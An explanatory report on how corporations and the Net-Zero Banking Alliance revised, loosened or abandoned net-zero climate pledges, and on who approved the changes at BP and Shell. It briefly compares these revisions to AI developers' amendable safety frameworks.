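# Revision and abandonment of corporate net-zero pledges, and what it suggests for amending AI safety policies

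## What is a net-zero pledge, and what counts as changing one?

A net-zero pledge is a company's public promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to a low level by a set year, often 2050, and to balance the rest by removing an equal amount from the atmosphere. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier, in *Zeroing In On Net-Zero*, trace the 2050 date to an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, that the world must reach net zero by 2050 at the latest to hold warming to 1.5°C. Companies then adopted the same goal, mostly without being legally required to. According to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*, 1,246 of the 1,957 large listed companies it follows now have a net-zero target, up from 417 in 2020.

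Between 2023 and 2026, many companies weakened or dropped their net-zero pledges. The oil companies BP and Shell weakened their emissions targets, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), a UN-backed group of banks, lost its largest members and closed. A pledge has several parts, and a company can change one without changing the others, so the significance of a retreat depends on which parts changed.

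### The parts of a pledge

*Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of 2,986 US-listed companies and the climate statements they published between 2000 and 2024. It counts a statement as a measurable target only if the statement is forward-looking and specifies the type of target, an amount and a year. A promise to become greener over time doesn't qualify because it gives no target type, amount or year.

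The year is the pledge's end date, and no common rule sets it. 2050 is usual, but more than three hundred companies have signed the Amazon-led Climate Pledge, which sets 2040. Since the end date may be decades away, most companies add an interim target for 2030 or 2035. Among the companies in the database with a long-term net-zero target, more than 85% also have an interim one. Interim targets matter because warming depends on how much carbon dioxide accumulates, not only on when emissions stop. A company that emits 100 units a year and cuts in a straight line to zero from 2025 to 2050 releases 1,250 units over that period. If it waits until 2045 to start cutting, it releases 2,250 units and still reaches zero in 2050.

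A percentage cut also needs a baseline, the year from which the company measures. A 40% cut is easier to achieve when measured from a year of unusually high emissions than from an ordinary one. Aldy and colleagues suggest that a large percentage on a high baseline could please both people who want ambition and people who worry about the cost, but they leave the question of how often companies do this to later work.

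Pledges also differ in whose emissions they count. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual set of accounting rules, sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company's own operations emit, Scope 2 comes from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 comes from its suppliers and from the use of its products. An oil company's Scope 3 includes the burning of the oil it sells, so ExxonMobil's 2022 pledge, which covers only its own operations, leaves out the larger share of emissions. A bank's Scope 3 includes its financed emissions, which are those of the companies and projects it lends to or invests in.

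The last part is the measure. An absolute target limits total emissions. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of energy or output, so a company can meet it while its total emissions rise. Suppose a cement maker produces 10 million tonnes of cement a year and emits 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.8 tonnes per tonne of cement. It pledges to cut that intensity by 25%, to 0.6, by 2030. If it meets the target exactly but produces 15 million tonnes of cement that year, it emits 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, an eighth more than before. An absolute target of a 25% cut would have limited it to 6 million tonnes. In general, if intensity falls by a fraction *x* and output grows by a fraction *g*, total emissions are multiplied by (1 − *x*)(1 + *g*). With a 25% intensity cut, total emissions rise if output grows by more than a third.

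Absolute targets have become more common. Excluding net-zero goals, about half of the emission-reduction targets in the database were intensity targets in 2010, but by 2024 more than three-quarters were absolute.

Even a pledge with all these parts is somewhat open to interpretation, because nobody has fixed how low the "low level" must be. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier informally asked business leaders and policymakers, and concluded that most industries are expected to cut emissions by roughly 95%. They thought a cut of 60 to 80% with rigorous offsets (credits for reductions or removals elsewhere) might be considered serious in steel, cement or aviation.

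### Why companies pledged

Very few companies had a net-zero target before the Paris climate conference of 2015, where governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier describe a surge in pledges before the Glasgow climate conference of 2021. Aldy and colleagues place the steepest rise among US companies soon after the Biden administration announced a national goal of net zero by 2050.

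Investors pressed companies hard on climate in those years. Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, called on companies to disclose how their business would fit a net-zero economy. ExxonMobil's chief executive mocked corporate climate goals in 2020 as a "beauty competition". In 2021 an activist hedge fund persuaded shareholders to elect three new directors, and the company made its pledge the next year. A pledge could also help a company recruit, charge some customers more, or persuade a government that regulation was unnecessary.

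Most of these reasons lie outside the company, and they can disappear. The Trump administration has since dropped the national net-zero goal, and Aldy and colleagues leave open how many companies will now delay or abandon their pledges. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, has already indicated that it will not go ahead with a net-zero transition plan because it considers current public policies inadequate. A few companies made their pledges conditional on public policy from the start. The US power producer Constellation Energy, for example, promised carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements".

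### A target, a membership and a validation

Three things tend to be called net-zero commitments. A company's own target is a statement in its reports, which it can revise itself. Membership of an alliance, as the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) was, is a promise to a group and subjects the company to the group's rules. Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, is far broader than the NZBA and lists 17,000 members, according to *A systematic review of the voluntary governance landscape* (Becker, McGivern and colleagues, 2026).

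Validation means that an outside body has checked the target against a standard. The best-known such body is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), founded by several environmental organizations and the UN Global Compact. Companies submit their targets to its subsidiary, SBTi Services, for checking, and more than 11,000 have set targets this way, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. SBTi is one of many bodies that publish net-zero guidance. Becker and colleagues found 36 voluntary documents on how an organization should reach net zero. Of these, 28 recommend a science-based target, but only half of those 28 name the scientific pathways it should follow.

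Validation does not guarantee that a target is demanding. In an opinion article, NewClimate Institute, a research group critical of the current system, gives the example of the fast-fashion company Shein. SBTi validated Shein's 2030 target, which allows its emissions to more than double from their 2021 level. H&M's target, a 56% cut, has the same kind of validation.

### How a pledge changes

Companies have found at least six ways to change a pledge.

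- The company lowers the number, as Shell did with its 2030 goal in March 2024, which Gabbatiss reported in *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal* (2024).
- It moves the date: PepsiCo announced in 2025 that it would aim for net zero by 2050 instead of 2040.
- It redefines the measure or the baseline, as the US utility Xcel Energy did when it followed an intensity target measured from 2003 with an absolute target measured from 2005.
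- It drops the interim target and keeps the 2050 goal, which is what Shell did with its 2035 target.
- It leaves an alliance but keeps its own target: Barclays left the NZBA in August 2025 and said that its aim of net zero by 2050 had not changed.
- It stops reporting the target, as the airline Finnair did with a goal that it first postponed and then erased, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

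Redefinition is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to judge. Accounting choices alone can make a company's reported emissions vary by a factor of about two, according to *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), a research summary from IIASA, an international institute in Austria. That difference is enough to outweigh the cuts that many interim targets require. Companies can also change a pledge's wording. Net Zero Tracker examined the world's 50 largest listed companies for weaker milestones, narrower coverage, and commitments that had become aspirations. It found more companies weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them, with most of the negative changes since 2024.

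Revising a target is normal. In the database of Aldy and colleagues, 83% of the companies that had announced an emission-reduction target revised one before its due year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target's ambition, 15% raised it and 44% left it unchanged. These are shares of revisions, not of companies, as Salvador points out in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (2026). Aldy and colleagues judge ambition by the level of the target, so a company that keeps its number but takes ten more years to reach it would seem to count as leaving its ambition unchanged, even though the delay allows more emissions in total.

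Counting pledges is therefore a poor way to detect a retreat, because a company that drops its 2030 goal but keeps its 2050 one is still counted. Net Zero Tracker reports that 92% of the governments and companies it follows kept the same or a similar target status over the past year. That may reflect stability, but it could also include companies that dropped their interim goals.

### Missing, changing and withdrawing

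A company misses a target when its emissions are still above the promised level in the due year. Xcel Energy missed its targets for 2012 and 2017. A company changes a target when it alters the terms before the due year, as PepsiCo did. It withdraws a target when it declares that the promise no longer stands, as the Brazilian meat company JBS did in July 2026 with its goal of net zero by 2040 (Best, *JBS scraps net-zero target in review of emissions goals*, 2026).

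Some announcements are warnings that fall short of all three. Walmart said in its 2025 report that it would probably miss its 2025 target, but it left the target in place, so anyone can still compare the result with it. Meta said in November 2026 that it was reconsidering its 2030 net-zero deadline because of the boom in artificial intelligence, according to eNCA's *Meta says 'reevaluating' 2030 net zero target amid AI buildout* (2026).

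The distinction matters because changing a target can hide a failure to meet it. If a company rewrites its 2030 target in 2028, it will report against the new version in 2030 and may well meet it. A low rate of missed targets therefore proves little unless someone has kept a record of the original targets. It is even worse when a company stops reporting on a target without explanation, because outsiders cannot tell whether the target was missed, changed or withdrawn.

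Esty and de Arriba-Sellier accepted that companies could revise or renege on voluntary commitments, but expected that doing so would damage their reputations and hurt them in the market and sometimes in court.

### Who gets a vote

A company's board or management usually sets its climate targets and can change them without anyone else's approval. Shareholders can influence these decisions by voting, but how much depends on the type of vote. In an advisory climate vote, also called "say on climate", shareholders vote on whether they support the company's climate plan. The result is not legally binding, but directors who ignore a heavy defeat may find it harder to get re-elected.

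Under UK company law, a special resolution needs 75% of the votes cast, while an ordinary resolution needs only a simple majority. Shareholders need a special resolution to change the company's constitution and, under the standard form of that constitution, to instruct the directors. A climate plan that wins 60% in an advisory vote passes but isn't binding, and the same 60% would not be enough to pass a special resolution.

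Developers of advanced AI have made similar promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is one example. The developer writes its own framework and can change it before any model reaches the level of risk at which a commitment would take effect, much as an oil company can change a 2030 target in 2028.

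## How did the Net-Zero Banking Alliance loosen its rules, lose its members and close?

Unlike a company revising its own target, the members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had written rules for changing their shared commitment, including the majority required. They voted three times: to tighten the target-setting rules in March 2024, to loosen them in April 2025, and to close the alliance in autumn 2025. The rules also let any bank leave with a week's notice, and many of the largest banks ended their commitment that way.

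### What the banks signed

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. The UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), a partnership between the UN's environment agency and the financial sector, convened it and ran its secretariat. Under the alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), each bank promised to align the emissions from its lending and investments with pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and hold warming to 1.5°C. Because a bank's own offices emit little, the promise mostly concerned its clients' emissions.

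The banks also agreed to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner within 18 months of joining, according to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023) required targets for at least one priority sector within 18 months, and for all or a substantial majority of the high-emitting sectors within 36 months. The nine sectors included coal, oil and gas, power generation, steel and agriculture. A founding member therefore had until October 2022 to set its first targets and until April 2024 to set most of the rest. Every bank had to report its progress each year and review its targets at least every five years.

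The commitment was qualified from the start. The detailed target-setting rules applied on a comply-or-explain basis, so a bank could depart from a rule if it gave a reason. The banks signed "with the expectation that governments will follow through" on their own climate commitments, which they could cite later if governments did not. The original text also left out the bonds and shares that banks help clients issue, which for some banks account for more emissions than lending does.

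### Voting, leaving and falling short

A change to the commitment or the target-setting rules began with a recommendation from the Steering Group, which under the 2023 rules consisted of 12 elected banks and one UN representative. All members then voted, with one vote per bank and at least a week's notice. The change passed if at least half of the members voted and two-thirds of the votes cast were in favour.

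As few as a third of the members could change the commitment for everyone. In an alliance of 120 banks, 60 votes made a quorum, and 40 of those 60 could pass a change. The UN had one seat on the Steering Group but no vote among the members, and the rules required its consent only for decisions that affected the secretariat.

Outsiders could not change the rules either. The Race to Zero campaign, which had accredited the alliance, once proposed criteria that would have required members to phase out fossil fuel financing. Tracey McDermott, then the alliance's chair, replied in a letter that the guidelines could change only through the alliance's own governance, as American Banker reported in *Bankers told they can ignore binding fossil-finance restrictions*. This protected members from stricter rules they had not chosen, but the public had no comparable protection if the rules were loosened.

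A bank could leave the alliance by giving the secretariat a week's notice, and the alliance then removed the bank's name from its public list. The rules did not require a departing bank to give a reason, keep its targets or continue reporting on them.

A bank that fell short faced a slower process. The secretariat checked each bank's public reports 18 months after the bank signed and every year after that. If it found a shortcoming, it agreed on a plan and timetable with the bank, which could get up to six more months. If the bank still fell short, the Steering Group could declare it "inactive" for up to six months or remove it. A bank on the Steering Group had to abstain if the decision would set a precedent for a similar shortcoming of its own.

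The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's heaviest penalty was removal, which had the same formal effect as resigning, so a bank that expected to be penalized could always resign first.

### The stricter rules of 2024

By March 2024 the alliance had 143 members with $74 trillion in capital. Its draft of new guidelines asked banks to disclose more but did not require them to coordinate their actions. People familiar with the matter described this as a compromise meant to prevent departures, according to BusinessLive's *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (2024).

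The new version was still stricter than the one it replaced. It extended the targets to capital markets work (arranging and underwriting clients' bonds and shares) and kept the 1.5°C goal. The vote "comfortably" met both thresholds, according to UNEP FI (2024). Triodos Bank, a Dutch bank that specializes in sustainable lending, voted against the rules because it thought them too weak, but stayed in the alliance. It objected that they only encouraged banks to disclose policies for the highest-emitting sectors.

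### The exits of December 2024 and January 2025

Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December 2024. Republican politicians had suggested that membership could breach antitrust law, but the bank gave no explicit reason for leaving. It said, "We have the capabilities to achieve our goals," in a statement carried by The Financial Express in *Goldman Sachs quits global climate coalition for banks* (2024). A person familiar with the decision attributed it largely to mandatory reporting rules, including the European Union's, according to American Banker's *Goldman Sachs exits climate alliance for banks*. That is a slightly odd reason to leave a voluntary group, since the rules would have applied either way, though a bank may not want to report under two systems.

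Wells Fargo followed on 20 December, and Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says It's Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024) gives no reason for its exit. Citigroup and Bank of America left before the end of the month. On 31 December Sarah Kemmitt, who led the secretariat, wrote to members that she expected more US banks to leave, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance*. Morgan Stanley left in the first days of January. JPMorgan Chase, the last of the six big US banks, left on 7 January, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025).

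Canada's six largest banks had left the alliance by the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025). Japanese lenders followed, according to Terra Daily.

Some of these banks had helped run the alliance. From July 2024 its Steering Group had 14 seats for banks, and UNEP FI listed Bank of America, Citigroup and Royal Bank of Canada among the banks that held them.

Little is public about who inside each bank made the decision to leave. The alliance's rules did not require a vote by the bank's shareholders or board. But for setting targets, its April 2025 guidance recommended approval by the bank's highest executive level and review by its top governance body.

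### What Wells Fargo dropped

Of the six US banks that left, only Wells Fargo had also withdrawn its own targets for financed emissions by the end of February 2025, according to ESG Today's *Wells Fargo Drops Net Zero Goal*.

On 28 February, ten weeks after it left the alliance, Wells Fargo announced that it was "discontinuing our sector-specific 2030 interim financed emissions targets", as quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo ditches net zero targets vilified by Trump administration* (2025). Those targets had covered industries such as oil and gas, power, steel, cars and aviation. The bank also dropped its goal of net zero by 2050 for financed emissions, which come from its clients and make up most of its total emissions. It kept its 2030 goals for sustainable finance and for its own operations, along with a 2050 goal for the bank itself, according to Smart Energy Decisions' *Wells Fargo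 Shifts Sustainability Strategy* (2025).

If Wells Fargo had dropped these goals while still a member, it would have breached the commitment, and the secretariat could have opened a case. After it left, nobody outside the bank had a formal say over its goals. The same is true of the other banks that left, even those that have kept every target.

Still, Wells Fargo disclosed its retreat more clearly than most, naming the promises it was ending and the date they ended. Goldman Sachs's statement referred to "our goals" without specifying them, so the statement alone would be little help to anyone checking later whether those goals had changed.

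### The looser guidance of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted to replace the 2024 guidelines. The trade-finance magazine GTR compared the texts in *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. In the two earlier versions, banks "shall" set targets, which the guidelines defined as mandatory. In the new version, banks "are recommended" to set them. The change of title from "Guidelines" to "Guidance" is consistent with this, as is the disclaimer at the front of the alliance's *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025) that the document creates no binding obligations for anyone.

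| | Before April 2025 | From April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the rules | Mandatory, on a comply-or-explain basis | Recommended |
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, "striving for 1.5°C" |
| First interim target | For 2030 or sooner | For 2030 or five years ahead, whichever is later |
| First targets set | Within 18 months of joining | Within 18 months, but only encouraged |
| Underwriting of bonds and shares | Required in targets from November 2025 | Recommended |

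The underwriting requirement therefore disappeared seven months before it was due to take effect. BankTrack, a group that campaigns on bank finance, had called it the main improvement in the 2024 update. The new wording on interim targets mattered mainly for banks that joined late. A bank that signed in 2027, for example, could have set its first interim target for 2032.

The banks gained less than the move from "shall" to "recommended" suggests, because a bank could already depart from a rule if it explained why. They mainly gained the freedom not to explain. Much of the old content survived as advice, such as annual progress reports, a transition plan within 12 months of setting targets, and independent checks on the reported numbers. A bank that had followed the 2024 guidelines could carry on as before. But the secretariat would have found it much harder to tell a bank that it had fallen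 short, since not following a recommendation is hardly a breach.

Furness reported for Reuters in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* (2025) that more than 80% of members took part in the vote and 90% of the votes were in favour of the change. That means at least 72% of all members backed it, more than twice the minimum the rules required. The alliance kept each bank's vote secret, and the campaign group Reclaim Finance called on members to declare their positions. Triodos left on the day of the announcement and called the new text "watered down".

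The alliance said it was responding to "changing external circumstances and member needs", according to Argus Media. Its chair, Shargiil Bashir of First Abu Dhabi Bank, argued that banks now knew much more than in 2021 about what was achievable. He also hoped the change would attract new members, including banks in countries with weaker climate commitments, according to The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally*.

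The argument about achievability has some merit. A bank's financed emissions depend on what its clients do, and a bank whose clients decarbonize slowly can meet a 1.5°C target only by dropping some of them. Critics replied that the alliance existed to create this pressure. Lucie Pinson, who directs Reclaim Finance, said that the members had chosen to follow the economy's emissions and no longer felt responsible for shaping them.

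### The summer exits and the closing vote

Departures slowed after April and then resumed. In July, HSBC became the first major UK bank to leave. It credited the alliance with helping banks set their first targets and said it was withdrawing "with this foundation in place", according to GTR's *SBTi urges banks to quit funding fossil fuel expansion*. HSBC had begun reviewing its interim targets for financed emissions in early 2025, months before it left.

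Barclays and UBS left in August. Barclays, which kept its own 2050 goal, said that "the organisation no longer has the membership to support our transition" (ESG Today, *Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations*, 2025).

On 27 August the Steering Group opened another vote, on whether the alliance should stop being a membership organization and turn its guidance into a "framework initiative" (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025). The alliance paused its work while members voted. On 3 October it announced that they had approved the proposal and that it would "cease operations immediately". *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (Jessop, 2025) and reports in ESG Dive and ESG Today gave the result but not the turnout or the size of the majority. Both figures had been known outside the alliance for the April vote that loosened its rules.

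Jeanne Martin of the campaign group ShareAction called it "bitterly disappointing" that the world's biggest banks had voted to step away from accountability. Several of the biggest banks had already left the alliance and could not vote.

### What came after

When the alliance closed, a spokesperson told ESG Dive that members had given a mandate to explore how to carry the work forward, and that banks would take part in the planning over the next six to twelve months. No new membership body had appeared by September 2026, when UNEP FI's website listed "Net-Zero Banking Resources" alongside the remaining climate alliances for other parts of finance.

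UNEP FI published guides to target-setting in cement, aviation and shipping between January and March 2026, and it credits its full collection of resources with helping almost 150 banks set more than 500 sectoral targets. UNEP FI's *Work Programme* (2025), the plan for 2026, includes climate as one of several themes under the Principles for Responsible Banking, a broader code that more than 350 banks have signed. Banks can join working groups and get feedback, but the plan names no successor to the alliance.

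The guidance is now in its fourth version, which came out with the closure and refers to "banks" where the third referred to members and signatories. A Korean edition, UNEP FI's *은행을 위한 기후 목표 설정 가이던스* (2026), provides for an independent review for any UNEP FI member that requests one, with details to follow. It also provides for regular reviews of the text as needed, whereas the alliance had promised one at least every three years. The closure also ended the members' two-thirds vote on changes to the text.

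Banks have since weakened their targets. *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), from the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, assessed 36 large banks and found that they had reduced their ambition overall in the past three years. Some had cancelled commitments. None of the banks that the centre assessed throughout those years set a new 2030 target in 2026.

The closure probably doesn't explain all of this. Banks set the most sectoral targets in 2022 and 2023, before any of the big US banks left. The founding members had to meet their 18-month and 36-month deadlines in those years, so some decline was to be expected once they had set the required targets. A bank setting a 2030 target in 2026 would also have only four years to meet it. The cancellations are better evidence of a retreat, because no deadline explains them.

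### Insurers, asset managers and asset owners

Most of the banking alliance's sister groups elsewhere in finance faced similar political pressure. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance ended in 2024 after several prominent members left. Its successor, the Forum for Insurance Transition, is a UN-led platform for dialogue among insurers, regulators and others, and publishes guidance on transition plans. It has more than 50 participating organizations, according to UNEP FI's *2025 in review* (2025). Insurers got this new body within about a year, but the banks did not get one.

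The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, for firms that invest other people's money, suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. In October 2025 it was still considering its next steps, according to Jessop.

The Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, whose members invest on their own account, has survived. It approved its current *Governance Document* (2025) in November 2025, a month after the banks' alliance closed. ESG Today counts it among the groups that had lost prominent members, so a few such departures did not always lead an alliance to close.

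### Did the alliance loosen its rules to keep its members?

The largest banks, at least, continued to leave after the alliance weakened its rules. It is harder to establish that the alliance weakened the rules to stop the exits, as is commonly said. The clearest report of a text written to prevent departures concerns the March 2024 draft, which led to stricter rules. Bashir discussed the April 2025 change in terms of what was achievable and attracting new members. The vote also followed a year-long strategic review, which must have begun well before Goldman Sachs left. The exits probably added urgency to a change the alliance was already discussing.

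The timing also fits this account poorly. The US and Canadian banks had all left by the end of January, so a vote in April could only have brought them back or kept other banks in. There is no sign that any US or Canadian bank returned.

Suppose a bank stays in the alliance as long as the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of following the rules and the political and legal pressure that comes with belonging. Loosening the rules reduces the burden but does little about the pressure, because the antitrust complaint was about competitors joining a group with common climate goals, and the banks still belonged to one. It also doesn't bring back the banks that left. Each exit by a comparable bank makes membership worth less to those that remain, so exits can continue even if nothing else gets worse.

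The Barclays statement fits this well, since Barclays complained about the missing members and not about the rules. Triodos fits too, because looser rules made membership less valuable to a bank that wanted a demanding standard.

The new guidance may have been aimed partly at *p*. It repeatedly stressed that each bank sets its targets "independently and individually". But the 2023 governance rules already let each bank choose its own actions, and that had not satisfied the alliance's critics in the United States.

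A rival explanation is that the work itself was becoming too demanding (in the terms above, *c* was rising). Deadlines for detailed transition plans were approaching and were also putting pressure on banks outside the United States, according to Reccessary's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses*. This could explain part of the first wave, when the stricter 2024 rules still applied. It does not explain the exits of HSBC, Barclays and UBS well, because they left after the plans had become optional.

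Departures may have paused between April and July because the looser rules persuaded some banks to stay for a while, or equally because the banks most exposed to US politics had already gone. The ballots were secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether HSBC, Barclays and UBS voted for the looser rules a few months before they left.

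## Who approved the changes to BP's and Shell's climate targets?

The board approved the changes at both companies. Neither company had voting rules like those that the members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance wrote for themselves. Shell held an advisory vote on its weaker targets two months after announcing them. BP held an advisory vote on its original plan in 2022, but then weakened the plan twice without holding another. BP's shareholders had one binding vote, in April 2026, when they rejected the board's request to end some of the company's climate reporting duties.

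### BP's first retreat, in 2023

In May 2022 BP put its net-zero plan to an advisory vote and won 88.5% of the votes cast. The plan included an interim target to cut Scope 3 emissions from the oil and gas that BP produces by 35–40% between 2019 and 2030.

Nine months later, in February 2023, BP lowered that aim to 20–30% without a shareholder vote. The smallest cut that would meet the aim fell from 35% to 20%, so BP could emit 80% of its 2019 level in 2030 instead of 65%, or 23% more. BP also reduced its planned cut in oil and gas production between 2019 and 2030 from 40% to 25%.

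Morningstar reported that BP had not put its weaker climate targets to investors, and they were not on the agenda for its annual general meeting (AGM) in April 2023. Investors who disliked the change could show it indirectly by voting against the chair, Helge Lund, or for a resolution from Follow This, a campaign group that files climate resolutions at oil companies. Lund received about 90% of the votes, and the resolution received 16.75%.

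The board could learn little from either result about what shareholders thought of the change itself. The Follow This resolution asked BP to align its 2030 target for Scope 3 emissions with the Paris Agreement rather than restore its 2022 plan, so investors who wanted the old plan back had no resolution to vote for.

The protest also faded, even though BP had not restored its earlier aim. Lund won 95.89% of the vote in April 2024, according to Argus Media's *BP defends pivot in face of investor discontent* (2025).

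### The second retreat, in 2025

BP changed its strategy again in late February 2025, moving investment from low-carbon businesses back to oil and gas. It planned to spend $10.5 billion a year, 75% of its capital spending, on finding and producing oil and gas, according to *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline* by the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group. BP also gave up its aim of producing less. It now planned to raise output to 2.4 million barrels a day, according to Follow This' *Report Analysis of Investor Opposition to BP Chair* (2026).

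BP also lowered its emissions targets. MN, a Dutch pension investor, pointed out that BP now expected to cut its carbon intensity by 8–10% by 2030, down from 15–20%. MN's statement appears in *Re-elect Helge Lund as Director at BP P.L.C*, an entry in a database of voting intentions run by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network. Because BP now planned to raise its output, meeting this intensity target would not necessarily reduce its total emissions.

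BP's profits and share price had lagged behind those of its rivals, and some shareholders had pushed it to concentrate on fossil fuels again (Speare-Cole, *Shareholders revolt against BP chair amid climate clash*, 2025). Elliott Management, an activist hedge fund, took a stake that February and added to the pressure (Morningstar, *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens*, 2026). The board's retreat therefore had support from some shareholders and opposition from others, but without a vote nobody could say how many were on each side.

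BP again held no vote on the new strategy, and opponents again voted against the chair's re-election instead. On 17 April 2025 Lund won 75.72% of the vote, about 20 percentage points less than a year earlier. According to Manifest's *Nearly a quarter of BP of investors vote against re-election of chair* (2025), this was the largest protest vote against a director of a FTSE 100 company (one of the 100 largest on the London Stock Exchange) since 2020, when nearly 43% of easyJet's investors opposed its chair.

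The protest had little effect on Lund, because BP had announced on 4 April that he intended to step down as chair. *bp Chairman Lund re-elected to board despite protest vote* (Herron, 2025) described the vote as "largely symbolic" for that reason. The announcement may have increased the protest vote, because some investors felt they could object without disrupting the board, or reduced it, because others saw no point in opposing someone who was about to leave.

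Investors gave different reasons for voting against Lund. Ten of them declared their opposition in PRI's database, and seven explained it there. Three of the seven complained that BP hadn't held a shareholder vote on the changes. KLP, a Norwegian pension company, objected that BP had eliminated significant climate targets "without seeking shareholder approval". Rathbones, a British wealth manager, noted that BP had done this for the second time in two years. AXA Investment Managers also objected to the new strategy. The other four criticized BP's climate strategy or its climate governance more generally.

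Legal & General's asset manager, one of BP's ten largest shareholders, called the lack of a vote a "substantial governance issue", according to Follow This. Herron reported that it also objected to the new strategy's effect on BP's climate commitments. An advisory vote would have addressed the complaint about governance but not the objection to the strategy.

### The UK rule on large dissent

The vote against Lund was large enough to trigger Provision 4 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, under which a company should respond publicly when 20% or more of the votes go against the board's recommendation. According to ACCR, the company first explains how it will consult its shareholders. It then publishes an update on the consultation within six months, and in its next annual report it describes what effect the feedback had on the board's decisions. The Code works on a comply-or-explain basis,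 and the provision does not require the board to change the decision that shareholders opposed.

BP's first retreat did not lead to a formal consultation because shareholder dissent in 2023 stayed below the threshold. Around 10% opposed Lund that year, and 16.75% backed the Follow This resolution against the board's advice. A formal consultation followed in 2025, when 24.28% opposed Lund.

BP responded on 21 July with a short statement, *Response to Resolution 3 Voting Result at 2025 AGM* (2025). BP said that shareholders had "strongly supported" Lund's re-election but acknowledged that some had not. It said it had spoken to those investors about their reasons, and that their views had helped inform the choice of the next chair. BP named Albert Manifold to that post the same day and promised a final summary in its annual report. The statement does not mention climate targets, the February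 strategy or the missing vote.

BP did what the provision required at that stage. But the search for a new chair had begun before the vote, so the consultation did not cause it. Under the provision, the company must consult its critics, but it also writes the account of what they said. Someone who read only BP's statement could not have told what the dissenting investors objected to.

### The vote of April 2026

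At Manifold's first AGM as chair, on 23 April 2026, the board proposed Resolution 23 to revoke two earlier shareholder resolutions on climate reporting. The 2015 resolution requires BP to report on its operational emissions, how its portfolio would fare in different climate scenarios, and its low-carbon investment, executive incentives and public policy positions, according to ESG Today's *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures*. The 2019 resolution requires BP to describe how its strategy is consistent with the Paris Agreement's goals.

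The board had supported both resolutions when shareholders passed them, but it could not drop them on its own. BP (2026) explained in the notice of the meeting that shareholders had passed them as special resolutions, which made them part of the company's constitution, and that they "continue to bind bp". Removing them required another special resolution, with 75% of the votes cast.

BP's board argued that newer rules had largely replaced the two resolutions. Since 2021 the UK's financial regulator has required listed companies to report on climate risks under an international framework, and climate reporting entered the Companies Act in 2022. Investors wanted disclosures they could compare across companies, and requirements that applied only to BP made that harder. BP also stressed that its net-zero ambition was unchanged.

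This case is reasonable for much of the 2015 resolution, which overlaps heavily with what companies now have to publish, but it is weaker for the 2019 one. General climate reporting rules are mostly about risks to the company, and a company can describe those in full without saying whether its strategy fits the Paris goals. Rathbones made this objection in PRI's *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C*, arguing that the 2019 wording "crucially links" BP's reporting to the Paris Agreement. Lothian Pension Fund, a Scottish investor, objected to combining the two resolutions in one vote. A shareholder who was willing to give up the 2015 resolution but wanted to keep the 2019 one could only vote for or against dropping both.

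#### A dispute about another resolution

By the time of the meeting, investors were also angry that BP had left a new resolution off the agenda. Follow This and 16 investors with more than €1 trillion under management had filed it to ask how BP's strategy would hold up if demand for oil and gas fell. BP confirmed that the group had enough support to file but said that the text did not comply with company law or BP's own articles of association, according to Follow This' *Resolution 23* (2026). Shell accepted an almost identical resolution for its own meeting that May.

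Manifold gave two explanations for keeping a shareholder resolution off the 2026 ballot. In KeyFacts Energy's *Q&A With bp Chair Albert Manifold* (2026), published eight days before the meeting, he said that the board had "used its discretion" in 2023 to let shareholders vote on a Follow This resolution that was not legally valid, and had decided against doing so again. At the meeting, he told investors that "we are legally bound not to accept it", as Quartz reported. It is hard to see why the board would have had discretion in 2023 but not in 2026.

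Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the election of BP's chair, Manifold, because of the exclusion, and Legal & General's asset manager said it would do so. ISS, the other big voting adviser, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported Manifold.

#### The result

Resolution 23 won 47.47% of the votes cast, with 3.96 billion in favour and 4.39 billion against, according to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026). It therefore failed, and the reporting duties remain in force.

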